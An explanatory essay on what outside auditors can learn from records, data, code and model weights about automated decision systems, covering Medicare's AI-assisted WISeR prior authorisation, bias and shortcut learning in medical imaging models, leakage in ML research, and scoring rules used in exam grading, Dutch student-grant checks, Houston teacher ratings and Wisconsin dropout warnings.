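Outsiders rarely get files as complete as these. In a current US case, they have obtained nearly 2,000 pages about how a system is run, but apparently no file of its individual decisions. The system is used in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), run by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Since January 1, 2026, WISeR has introduced prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

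Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that these companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for any case that the patient wins on appeal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, also cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in CMS's guide that this cut is only 5–10%.

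EFF asked CMS for records in January under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public a right to request government documents. The request covered contracts, audits and any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. CMS had released nothing by late March, when EFF sued. The agency then began to hand over records, and EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces over 800 more pages, which EFF published on October 27.

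The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the demands and the replies:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three | Took "full responsibility" and said that it had dealt with most of the causes |
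| Zyter, Arizona | Providers and patients had received no decision letters | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said that clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denials raised questions | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline; CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment | None in the release |

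These letters are good evidence that the launch was disorderly and that the agency noticed, but they provide little evidence about the AI. A patient who waits 23 days for a letter may be in pain the whole time, but a broken mailing system could cause that delay as easily as a bad model. Hanson also notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

The September release shows that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. EFF also found that Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Comparing approval rates between states could therefore be misleading, because a high rate in Ohio during those months may mean that requests were not really reviewed.

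### What the Texas approval rates leave open

The numbers that look most like evidence about the AI come from Texas and were public before CMS released any records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, states that 62% of requests won approval initially and 84% did so after human review. Of every 100 requests, then, 38 were not approved at first, and reviewers later approved 22 of those, or 58%.

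That 58% may not be the software's error rate, because the software may not have denied those 38 requests at all. EFF comes close to treating it as one in its complaint, inferring that the AI systems "appear to be denying care at disproportionately high rates". West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports that Cohere Health, which handles Texas, approves most online requests in real time and cannot issue a denial until a clinician has reviewed the case. Some of the 38 may have been waiting for that review, and others may have lacked paperwork. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to submit, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In some cases the software may well have been wrong. The two percentages are not enough to tell which of these explanations applies.

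The complaint also compares Texas with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. That comparison is weak because WISeR covers only procedures that CMS suspects are overused, so even perfect reviewers would probably approve a smaller share of requests.

The Texas rates also cannot establish bias against any group, because they do not separate patients into groups. If two groups each submitted half of the requests, the overall rates would be 62% and 84% whether both groups had those rates or one group's rate rose from 74% to 94% and the other's from 50% to 74%. Human review could also hide a problem. EFF cites research that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them, and The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes EFF's concern about whether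 reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software. If they do not, a low rate of reversals would not show that the software's recommendations are sound.

To test for bias, an auditor would need a record of each request that includes the patient's group, the software's recommendation, the paperwork it received, the clinician's decision and the result of any appeal. To check whether the software predicts the wrong thing, the auditor would also need its target variable and data on the patient's later health. EFF's list of the released documents includes none of this information and no results from bias tests. The payment terms give the companies a reason to deny requests, but they don't show what the software was trained to predict.

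Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, who used hospital records from many states to examine WISeR's first six months. Steroid injections of the kind that WISeR covers fell by 7% in WISeR's six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Procedures that CMS had planned to include and then dropped showed no significant change, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the fall. However, Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures that patients went without would have been wasteful, because their data measure how much care people received. Working out how much care people needed would require following the patients whose requests the companies refused.

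## What do released training data, training code and model weights reveal?

Decision records show how a system performed on real patients, but they seldom explain why. An auditor can look for the cause in the training data, the training code or the model's weights (its parameters). Outsiders have done much of this work in medical imaging, because hospitals have released large collections of X-rays and researchers have released many models trained on them. Two of the most widely used collections are ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital.

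### Models that recognise the hospital

In 2020 several teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of them had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, would then separate the two groups perfectly. A model could use that difference as a shortcut, meaning a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

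DeGrave and colleagues did not test the published models themselves. They trained new ones of the same type on similar public data, then investigated them in four steps:

1. They tested the models on unused images from the original sources and on images from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain. The models lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images.
2. They looked for innocent explanations. Simpler models did no better in Spain. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in it.
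3. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.
4. They altered those parts. In one pair of images, giving the healthy patient's X-ray the marker from the COVID patient's X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

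The last step needs only query access, but the saliency maps, which need the weights, told the researchers what to alter.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing at another hospital would not have been enough to reveal them all. DeGrave and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at one hospital and still do so at another. If more men than women had COVID at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut for detecting COVID and still score well at the second.

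An auditor can also check a data set for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each test for one specific kind of difference between the COVID and non-COVID images. It reports that sharpness and contrast separated the two groups in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, because each detective tests for only one kind of difference.

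Models that analyse tissue samples have a similar problem, because laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the internal representations of ten public models identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on one of these models named the wrong cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten. Some models are affected more than others, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 20 models ranked in much the same order on three different benchmarks. A hospital choosing among public models could therefore use such a ranking, but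 it would still need to test its choice on its own slides.

### Missed diagnoses and missing patients

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used public X-rays to study which patients' illnesses a model misses. They trained models on three collections separately and on all three combined (707,626 images). For each group of patients, they calculated the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy.

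In MIMIC-CXR the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the models were too likely to classify these patients as healthy. If the models had been less accurate for them in general, both kinds of error would have been more common.

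Under-representation may explain some of the models' errors, but it cannot explain all of them. Only 6% of the MIMIC-CXR images showed Hispanic patients and about 2% showed patients under 20, but women appeared in 48% of the images and the models still missed their illnesses more often. Errors in the labels may also contribute. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If doctors miss more illness in some patients, the labels contain that error too. An auditor with the images can ask specialists to read a sample again, which would be impossible with only a table of group sizes.

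The pattern also differed in ChestX-ray14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. This dataset may be unusual, because its test set had very few patients over 80 and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

For skin disease, outsiders first had to build a suitable test set because most public collections consisted largely of light-skinned patients and suspected cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), in which a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. DDI has 656 images of 78 diseases, with over 200 images in each of three skin-tone groups, according to *DDI-CoCo* (2024). *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early version of the team's study, reported that existing models did worse on these images than on their original test sets. The team could test only a few models because most developers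 did not share theirs. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the models did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on diverse images narrowed the gap.

However, the effects of skin tone and disease are hard to separate. A model might fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema because its training data included little dark skin, or because it included no eczema. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used public data and models to compare the two explanations. They trained a model on skin-cancer images, froze its weights, and fitted a simple classifier to its features. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each category, was 0.62 on familiar conditions. It was 0.21 on a collection of mostly other skin diseases, where guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14.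 The classifier had been fitted to the new categories, so the low score meant that the model's features barely distinguished them.

On DDI, the same model's scores differed by 0.14 between its best and worst skin-tone groups, and the lightest group had the worst results. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that missing diseases matter more than skin tone. That is probably right for this model, but the comparison is rough. On DDI the model had to judge only whether a growth was malignant, so the scores are on a different scale, and each group had just 55–77 test images. It is also too early to dismiss skin tone, since *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be higher on lighter skin. Even so, adding only images of cancer on dark skin would not solve the eczema problem.

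### What auditors have found inside public models

When developers release a model's weights, outsiders can audit the model itself instead of building one like it. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR images paired with radiologists' reports. They ran it on five public datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

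CheXzero matched or beat radiologists on several diagnoses, but the rate at which it missed illness varied more between patient groups than theirs did. The comparison used 666 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Only about 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, so the result for race may rest on a few dozen images. In the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, which gives firmer evidence, CheXzero more often labelled ill patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18–40.

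Yang and colleagues then froze CheXzero and trained probes on its second-to-last layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal calculations. The probes identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92, although nobody had trained the model to recognise race or sex. Three radiologists identified race from the same X-rays little better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that this demographic information might drive the missed diagnoses.

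A follow-up casts doubt on that explanation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether removing the information changes the diagnoses:

1. Take the numbers with which a frozen model represents each X-ray.
2. Subtract the part that a linear formula can predict from the patient's race.
3. Train a new diagnostic classifier on what remains.
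4. Compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original numbers.

Across six models, removing information about race lowered the average AUC by only 0.0015, while removing signs of heart failure lowered it by 0.018. Removing race also did not make the models fairer, as the gap in AUC between the racial groups with the best and worst results was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. CheXzero, too, had a large racial gap but depended little on race. The method removes only linear traces, and a more complex probe could still recover race afterwards, so the models may still use race in ways the test missed. Even so, an auditor who finds that a model encodes race has not yet found the cause of a disparity, and deleting that information may not reduce the disparity.

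Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, audited five newer models with public weights. They chose 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images so that every combination of sex and age band had the same mix of diagnoses. Otherwise, a model could appear biased against a group only because that group had more hard cases. They found no gap by sex or age, but two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, missed all 432 collapsed lungs. A fairness check alone would not detect this failure, because it was the same in every group.

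The two models also gave fluent reasons for their wrong answers, such as that the lungs were "well-expanded". Kale and Bajwa probed the models' internal calculations and found some information about the collapsed lungs that the answers did not reflect. But many patients in ChestX-ray14 already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, and the probes did much worse on images without one, which shows that they had partly been detecting the treatment. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the probes reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 while the models still missed every case. This is better evidence that the internal calculations contain information about the condition itself, although an outline does not rule out a drain elsewhere in the image.

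### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which usually makes its reported accuracy too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists eight types. In one common type, the same patient appears in both the training set and the test set.

Suppose that a researcher has two X-rays from each of 1,000 patients. The researcher shuffles the 2,000 images, trains a model on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. About 320 of the test images will then come from patients whose other X-ray was in the training set. The model may recognise such a patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis it learned. Suppose that it gets 95% of these images right, but only 70% of images from new patients:

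| Test images | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's other X-ray was in the training set | 320 | 304 |
| Patient is new to the model | 80 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 360 |

A researcher might report 90% accuracy for a model that would reach only 70% on a hospital's new patients. An auditor can look for the error by checking whether any patient number appears in both the training and test sets. To measure how much this overlap affects the reported accuracy, the auditor assigns each patient to only one set, retrains the model and tests it again.

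Leakage can also occur when a model uses information that would not yet be available when it makes a real prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The sepsis scores that improved after doctors had begun treatment had a similar flaw. This mistake is easy to make with hospital databases. As Kim and colleagues note, the Boston hospital's diagnosis codes date from the patient's discharge, so some record conditions that doctors confirmed only after the X-ray. A model that used those codes to interpret the X-ray would use information that no doctor had at the time. An auditor can catch this by checking when each input became available.

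Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one radiology review on the list, 39 of 50 papers had such problems, and in another, 16 of 62 did. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so these figures do not give an overall rate. They probably also understate the number of flawed papers, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

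Leakage is hard to spot from a paper because an accurate description can omit the detail that would reveal it. For example, a paper might state that the researchers filled in missing values and set aside 20% of the data for testing, without giving the order. If they filled in the values first, using averages from the whole data set, information from the test cases entered the training data. Splitting the data first can avoid this. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited over 600 times before anyone found its leakage.

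Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 studies of civil war prediction whose complete code and data were available. They found leakage in four, the only four to claim that complex models beat a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage almost disappeared. In one study, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

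### Why one release is seldom enough

An auditor needs both the code and the data to see some faults. For example, a line of code that shuffles images before splitting them causes leakage in ChestX-ray14, which averages between three and four images per patient. The same line is harmless in VinDr, a Vietnamese collection with one image per patient.

| The auditor has | What they can check | What remains unanswered |
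|---|---|---|
| Code without data | How the developer split the data, what the model predicts, the order of the steps | Whether patients appear twice, who is missing, whether the labels are right |
| Data without code | Group sizes, duplicates, markings that reveal the hospital | Which cases the developer used for training, how they cleaned them, what the model predicts |
| Weights alone | How the model behaves on new cases, what its internal layers encode | Whether the "new" cases were in the training data, why the model learned what it did |

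In practice, weights alone are not enough to show whether a model was trained on the data used to test it. Kim and colleagues left CheXzero and two other models out of their main analysis because their training data overlapped with the test images. They could do this only because they knew what the training data were. Rerunning a developer's reported test also requires the exact test cases and settings.

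Findings from public data also may not apply to a commercial product. DeGrave and colleagues and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained their own models, so they showed what can go wrong with such data. A company that bought images from other hospitals may have avoided those faults or introduced different ones, and hospitals using its product can rarely find out which. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a review covering a decade found that fewer than 30% of authorised devices had disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data.

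## What have code and records revealed about grading, teacher ratings and student checks?

Some of the best-documented scoring systems in education involve no machine learning. They apply a fixed rule with every step written by a person, so anyone who has the rule and a student's details can work out the student's result. To do the same for a learned model, an auditor needs the training code plus either the data or the finished model. Auditors also need data for fixed rules, because a rule does not show how many people in each group it will affect.

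### A-level grades and a school's past results

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for the grade that each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students. For most classes, it then used a formula to decide how many of each grade the school would get, and gave them out in order of rank. The method appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a technical report that came out on A-level results day, August 13. For each grade, the formula was:

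share of students = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in the previous three years. q is the share expected from this year's students, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the school's past students. The last term, r, is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Here is an invented class of 20 in which everyone's earlier results are known, so r = 1:

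| Grade | Past results (C) | Prediction for past students (p) | Prediction for this class (q) | C + q − p | Grades awarded | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 40% | 35% | 35% | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| D | 20% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 3 | 2 |

This year's class is a little stronger than earlier ones, so it gets three As where past results alone would have given it two. But nobody at the school got an A* in the last three years, so nobody gets one now, although national data suggest that one student in this class would. The top-ranked student gets an A even if the teacher was right to expect an A*. (Ofqual also adjusted grade boundaries nationally, which could move students who were close to one.)

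Ofqual did not trust the formula for small classes, because a school that enters four students a year has only a dozen past results to base grades on. It measured class size by combining the current year's entries with past ones. If a subject had five or fewer entries on this measure, the teachers' grades stood, so the student who lost an A* in the class of 20 would have kept it in a class of four. Between five and 15, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the formula's, and above 15 it used the formula alone.

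Anyone could find this difference by reading the report, but working out who benefited took data. Teachers' grades were on average well above past results, so small classes, which are more common in fee-paying independent schools, tended to gain. According to Ofqual's figures, the share of A* and A grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2.0 points at comprehensives. Class size probably explains part of that gap, but totals by type of school aren't enough to work out how much.

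A method can also be hard to read correctly, even with its documentation. FFT Education Datalab, a group of education analysts, studied the technical documents and at first thought that one step put larger schools at a disadvantage. It corrected its post on August 17 after realising that the step did not. Other people had published their own readings of the same documents, and FFT credits two of them with helping it understand the model.

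Outsiders had only a few days to check Ofqual's grading formula. In its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), Ofqual told schools that it would not release the precise details until results day, because some schools would otherwise try to work out their results early. The concern was reasonable, and it implies that a school could have checked much of its own calculation. No outsider could have checked the whole country's results, because that required every school's rankings and past results. By the time experts could study the method, students already had their grades, and nearly two in five A-level grades were lower than the teacher's. On August 17 the government dropped the formula and awarded teachers' grades.

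The Royal Statistical Society had earlier offered Ofqual two of its fellows as experts. In *Professor Deborah Ashby OBE and Sharon Witherspoon MBE, RSS to Ed Humpherson*, a letter to the statistics regulator, the Society's president and vice-president wrote that Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few independent members. Ofqual would consider the fellows only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, which would have bound them for five years, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*.

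Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, disputed this account in a reply on August 21. He told the Society that it had received assurances about the agreement's purpose on July 3 and that its comments had caused "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion" (Ofqual, 2020). Ofqual also published the agreement. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) answered three days later, defending their description of it. They had never asked for advisers to give a running commentary, so the disagreement was over what the experts could say afterwards. Ofqual had a good reason for secrecy before results day, but it is much harder to see why that reason would have lasted until 2025.

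The Society's letter led to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020). In December, Ofqual (2020) described a project to share exam data with outside researchers, with safeguards for small groups whose members might be identifiable.

### Parcoursup's national code

Published code can leave out the part of a system that matters most to applicants. In May 2018 the French government released the source code of Parcoursup, the national platform for higher education admissions. The code shows how the platform takes each course's ranking of its applicants, applies quotas such as the one for scholarship students, and sends offers in order.

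The universities produce the rankings. Many admissions panels used their own formulas to weigh marks and other information, and French law protected these formulas as part of the panels' confidential deliberations. A rejected applicant could learn from the national code how a ranking turned into an offer, but not why the course had ranked someone else higher. Studying the national code therefore could not reveal whether a course marked down applicants from certain schools. In April 2020 France's Constitutional Council ruled that institutions must publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms, which still reveals less than releasing the formulas would.

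### How DUO chose students to check

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a rule that fits on a page. Students who lived away from their parents got a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO scored more than 350,000 students to help decide whose address to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the rule in full:

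risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + correction)

The education factor runs from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the lowest vocational levels. Younger students and those registered near their parents get more points. The correction, which applies only to some students over 20, depends on mismatches in recorded ages and on how long the student has lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. With a correction of zero, four students would score as follows:

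| Student | Calculation | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest vocational levels, aged 18, 500 metres from parents | 1.2 × 100 | 120 | Very high |
| Lowest vocational levels, aged 21, 3 km from parents | 1.2 × 65 | 78 | High |
| University, aged 21, 3 km from parents | 0.8 × 65 | 52 | Medium |
| University, aged 21, 30 km from parents | 0.8 × 20 | 16 | Very low |

The two students in the middle rows differ only in what they study, and only the vocational student counts as high risk. An auditor can see this from the rule alone. However, the rule does not use migration background, and its effect on students with a migration background depends on where they live and study.

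It isn't obvious whether each criterion raises or lowers a group's scores. In the 2014 data, students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, both of which raised their scores. They were also more likely to be over 22, which lowered their scores. Only data could show that the overall effect went against them.

The earliest figures came from journalists. In 2023, lawyers told reporters that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases (97.6%) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO asked to investigate. Students who find a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked, so this is a poor estimate of the share among all checked students. The figure was still alarming, and DUO stopped using the risk model in June 2023.

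The consultancy PwC then investigated for the government. It had no data on students' backgrounds, so it used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. Such a proxy tends to hide part of a disparity. Suppose an agency checks 6% of students with a migration background and 2% of other students, a ratio of 3. It will check 4.4% of students in a neighbourhood where 60% have a migration background, and 2.8% in one where 20% do. Comparing the two neighbourhoods therefore gives a ratio of only about 1.6.

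Statistics Netherlands later supplied better data. The education minister told parliament in a written answer that the bias now looked stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

The statistics office did this without identifying any student. It provided counts, rounded to the nearest ten, for each combination of education, age and distance, and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Such counts are nearly enough to audit a fixed rule with three main inputs, because everyone in a combination gets the same score, apart from the correction. An auditor can score each combination once and multiply by the number of people in it. The method would fail for a model with 40 inputs, because few students would share a combination.

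Holstege and colleagues used the same case to test a tool for auditors who have no data on protected attributes at all. The software starts with all students in one cluster and keeps splitting it, looking for groups that the rule treats differently. The researchers then checked the differences on the 20% of students whom they had held back. Afterwards they used the national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background:

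| Cluster of students in 2014 | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| More often vocational, living closer to parents | 50% | 41% |
| More often in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University only, typically living far from parents | 3% | 10% |

The clusters correlate with migration background, as the researchers hoped, but they mostly repeat the rule, which anyone with access to it could have read directly. The researchers needed the national statistics to show that the cluster with the largest share of high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European migration background. The tool is likely to be more useful when the rule is secret or too complicated to read.

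An auditor who read only the rule would also have missed how DUO's staff used the scores. Staff chose by hand whom to visit, and they picked students registered within 2 km of their parents more often than expected from the scores alone. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* therefore examines manual selection and home visits as well as the risk profile.

Nobody can tell from these records how often the rule was right about students in general, because only 3,179 students in the data for 2014 and 2019 had a manual review and nobody knows how many of the others were misusing the grant. The rule's accuracy matters legally because European law allows indirect discrimination if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The government concluded that type of education was too weakly related to misuse to justify including it in the profile, according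 to another answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024). The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria. It also found that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm, Computable reports.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) counts vocational students among the people whom the system wrongly singled out. The clearest disparity in the rule itself was by type of education, which the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover, so a different disparity made the rule unlawful under that act.

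The government apologised in March 2024 and decided that November to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had come out of the risk-based checks since 2012. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter from the education minister dated April 2, 2026, accepts that the state is liable for the harm and sets out compensation:

- About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will get an offer of €500.
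- About 10,000 people who had a penalty will get an offer of €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment, which may come out lower.
- Up to 4,000 people whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 have to come forward themselves, because DUO has no accurate list of them.

The minister expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO began reversing penalties in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028. It planned to start compensation after the summer of 2026 and complete it in 2030. Some of the money will go to people who really were living at home. The minister accepts this because the government treats the evidence in every case as unlawfully obtained. DUO will run the scheme itself, although some former students doubt it can judge their claims objectively.

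### Teacher ratings that nobody could recompute

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had access to neither the scoring rule nor the data behind their ratings. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a value-added system from the software company SAS. A value-added score compares pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicts from their earlier tests. If the model predicts a class average of 70 and the class averages 66, the teacher's score falls. The predictions depend on many other pupils' results, so a teacher who wanted to check a score would need those records as well as the software.

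Teachers' jobs could depend on the scores. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. Seven teachers and their union sued. NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS* lists their complaints, including that the scores were inaccurate and unfair.

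The argument that succeeded was about procedure. Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a state cannot take away a person's property without due process of law, and a teacher's contract can make the job a form of property. The reasoning in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. Before dismissing a teacher, a district must explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show that they are mistaken.
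2. A score can be wrong because of anything from a typing error in the data to a fault in the code.
3. A teacher can find such an error only by recomputing the score, which the secrecy of the software prevents.
4. The teacher therefore has no meaningful way to contest the dismissal.

The court had good evidence for the third step. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code during the lawsuit than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

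The judge, Stephen Smith, let this claim go to trial but rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational government to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. He also saw no need to make SAS reveal its algorithm, because a public body that cannot give people due process while using a secret algorithm can stop using the algorithm to dismiss them.

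The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the union's announcement, which Ravitch reposted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The AFT, the national teachers' union, reported that the district also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The teachers won because nobody could check the scores, so the case did not determine whether the scores were good measures of teaching.

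### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the only learned model among these cases that outsiders have tested against what happened to students. From 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction used it to estimate how likely each middle school pupil was to finish high school on time, and to label each one low, moderate or high risk. Each year the department fitted new models to the records of five earlier groups of pupils. The models used over 40 facts about each pupil, including race, family income and test scores. A list of inputs shows that the system used race, but not how much race affected anyone's score.

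In October 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked the Department of Public Instruction for its validation studies, contracts and lists of data fields. The correspondence, in *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, shows that the department released records about DEWS but removed figures for groups of fewer than 20 students, to protect privacy, and the names of its data fields, for security.

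In April 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published Feathers's findings. In the department's own analysis, the rate of false alarms (warnings about students who go on to graduate on time) was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students.

The same month, academics with access to nearly a decade of the department's data and models reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the scores were more accurate for non-white students. DEWS underestimated everyone's chance of graduating, but it underestimated white students' chances more. Among students whose real chance was 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students closer to 60%.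 A school that worked down the list from the lowest score would therefore reach white students before equally at-risk non-white students.

Both findings can be true if the false alarm rate means the share of eventual graduates who had received a warning. An invented example with 1,000 students in each group shows how:

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
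| Receive a high-risk warning | 60 | 520 |
| Receive a warning and graduate anyway | 45 | 350 |
| Share of warnings that are wrong | 75% | 67% |
| Share of graduates who had a warning | 5% | 47% |

In this example, a warning about a Black student is more likely to be right than one about a white student, but among students who will graduate, Black students are far more likely to be warned. Which figure matters more depends on what a warning does. If it brings tutoring, the white students who miss out may be the ones with a complaint. If it lowers teachers' expectations, Black students bear most of the harm. The records don't show which effect the warnings had. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin never systematically recorded what schools did in response.

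Perdomo and colleagues could still test whether the warnings raised graduation rates. Students got the high-risk label if their score, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students just under that line were almost identical to those just over it, apart from the label, so the researchers compared graduation rates on the two sides, a method called regression discontinuity design. Among 1,888 students very close to the line, the label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from −2.0 to 11.6, so it may have helped quite a lot or not at all. The estimate is also weak evidence about students with the very lowest scores, who were nowhere near the line.

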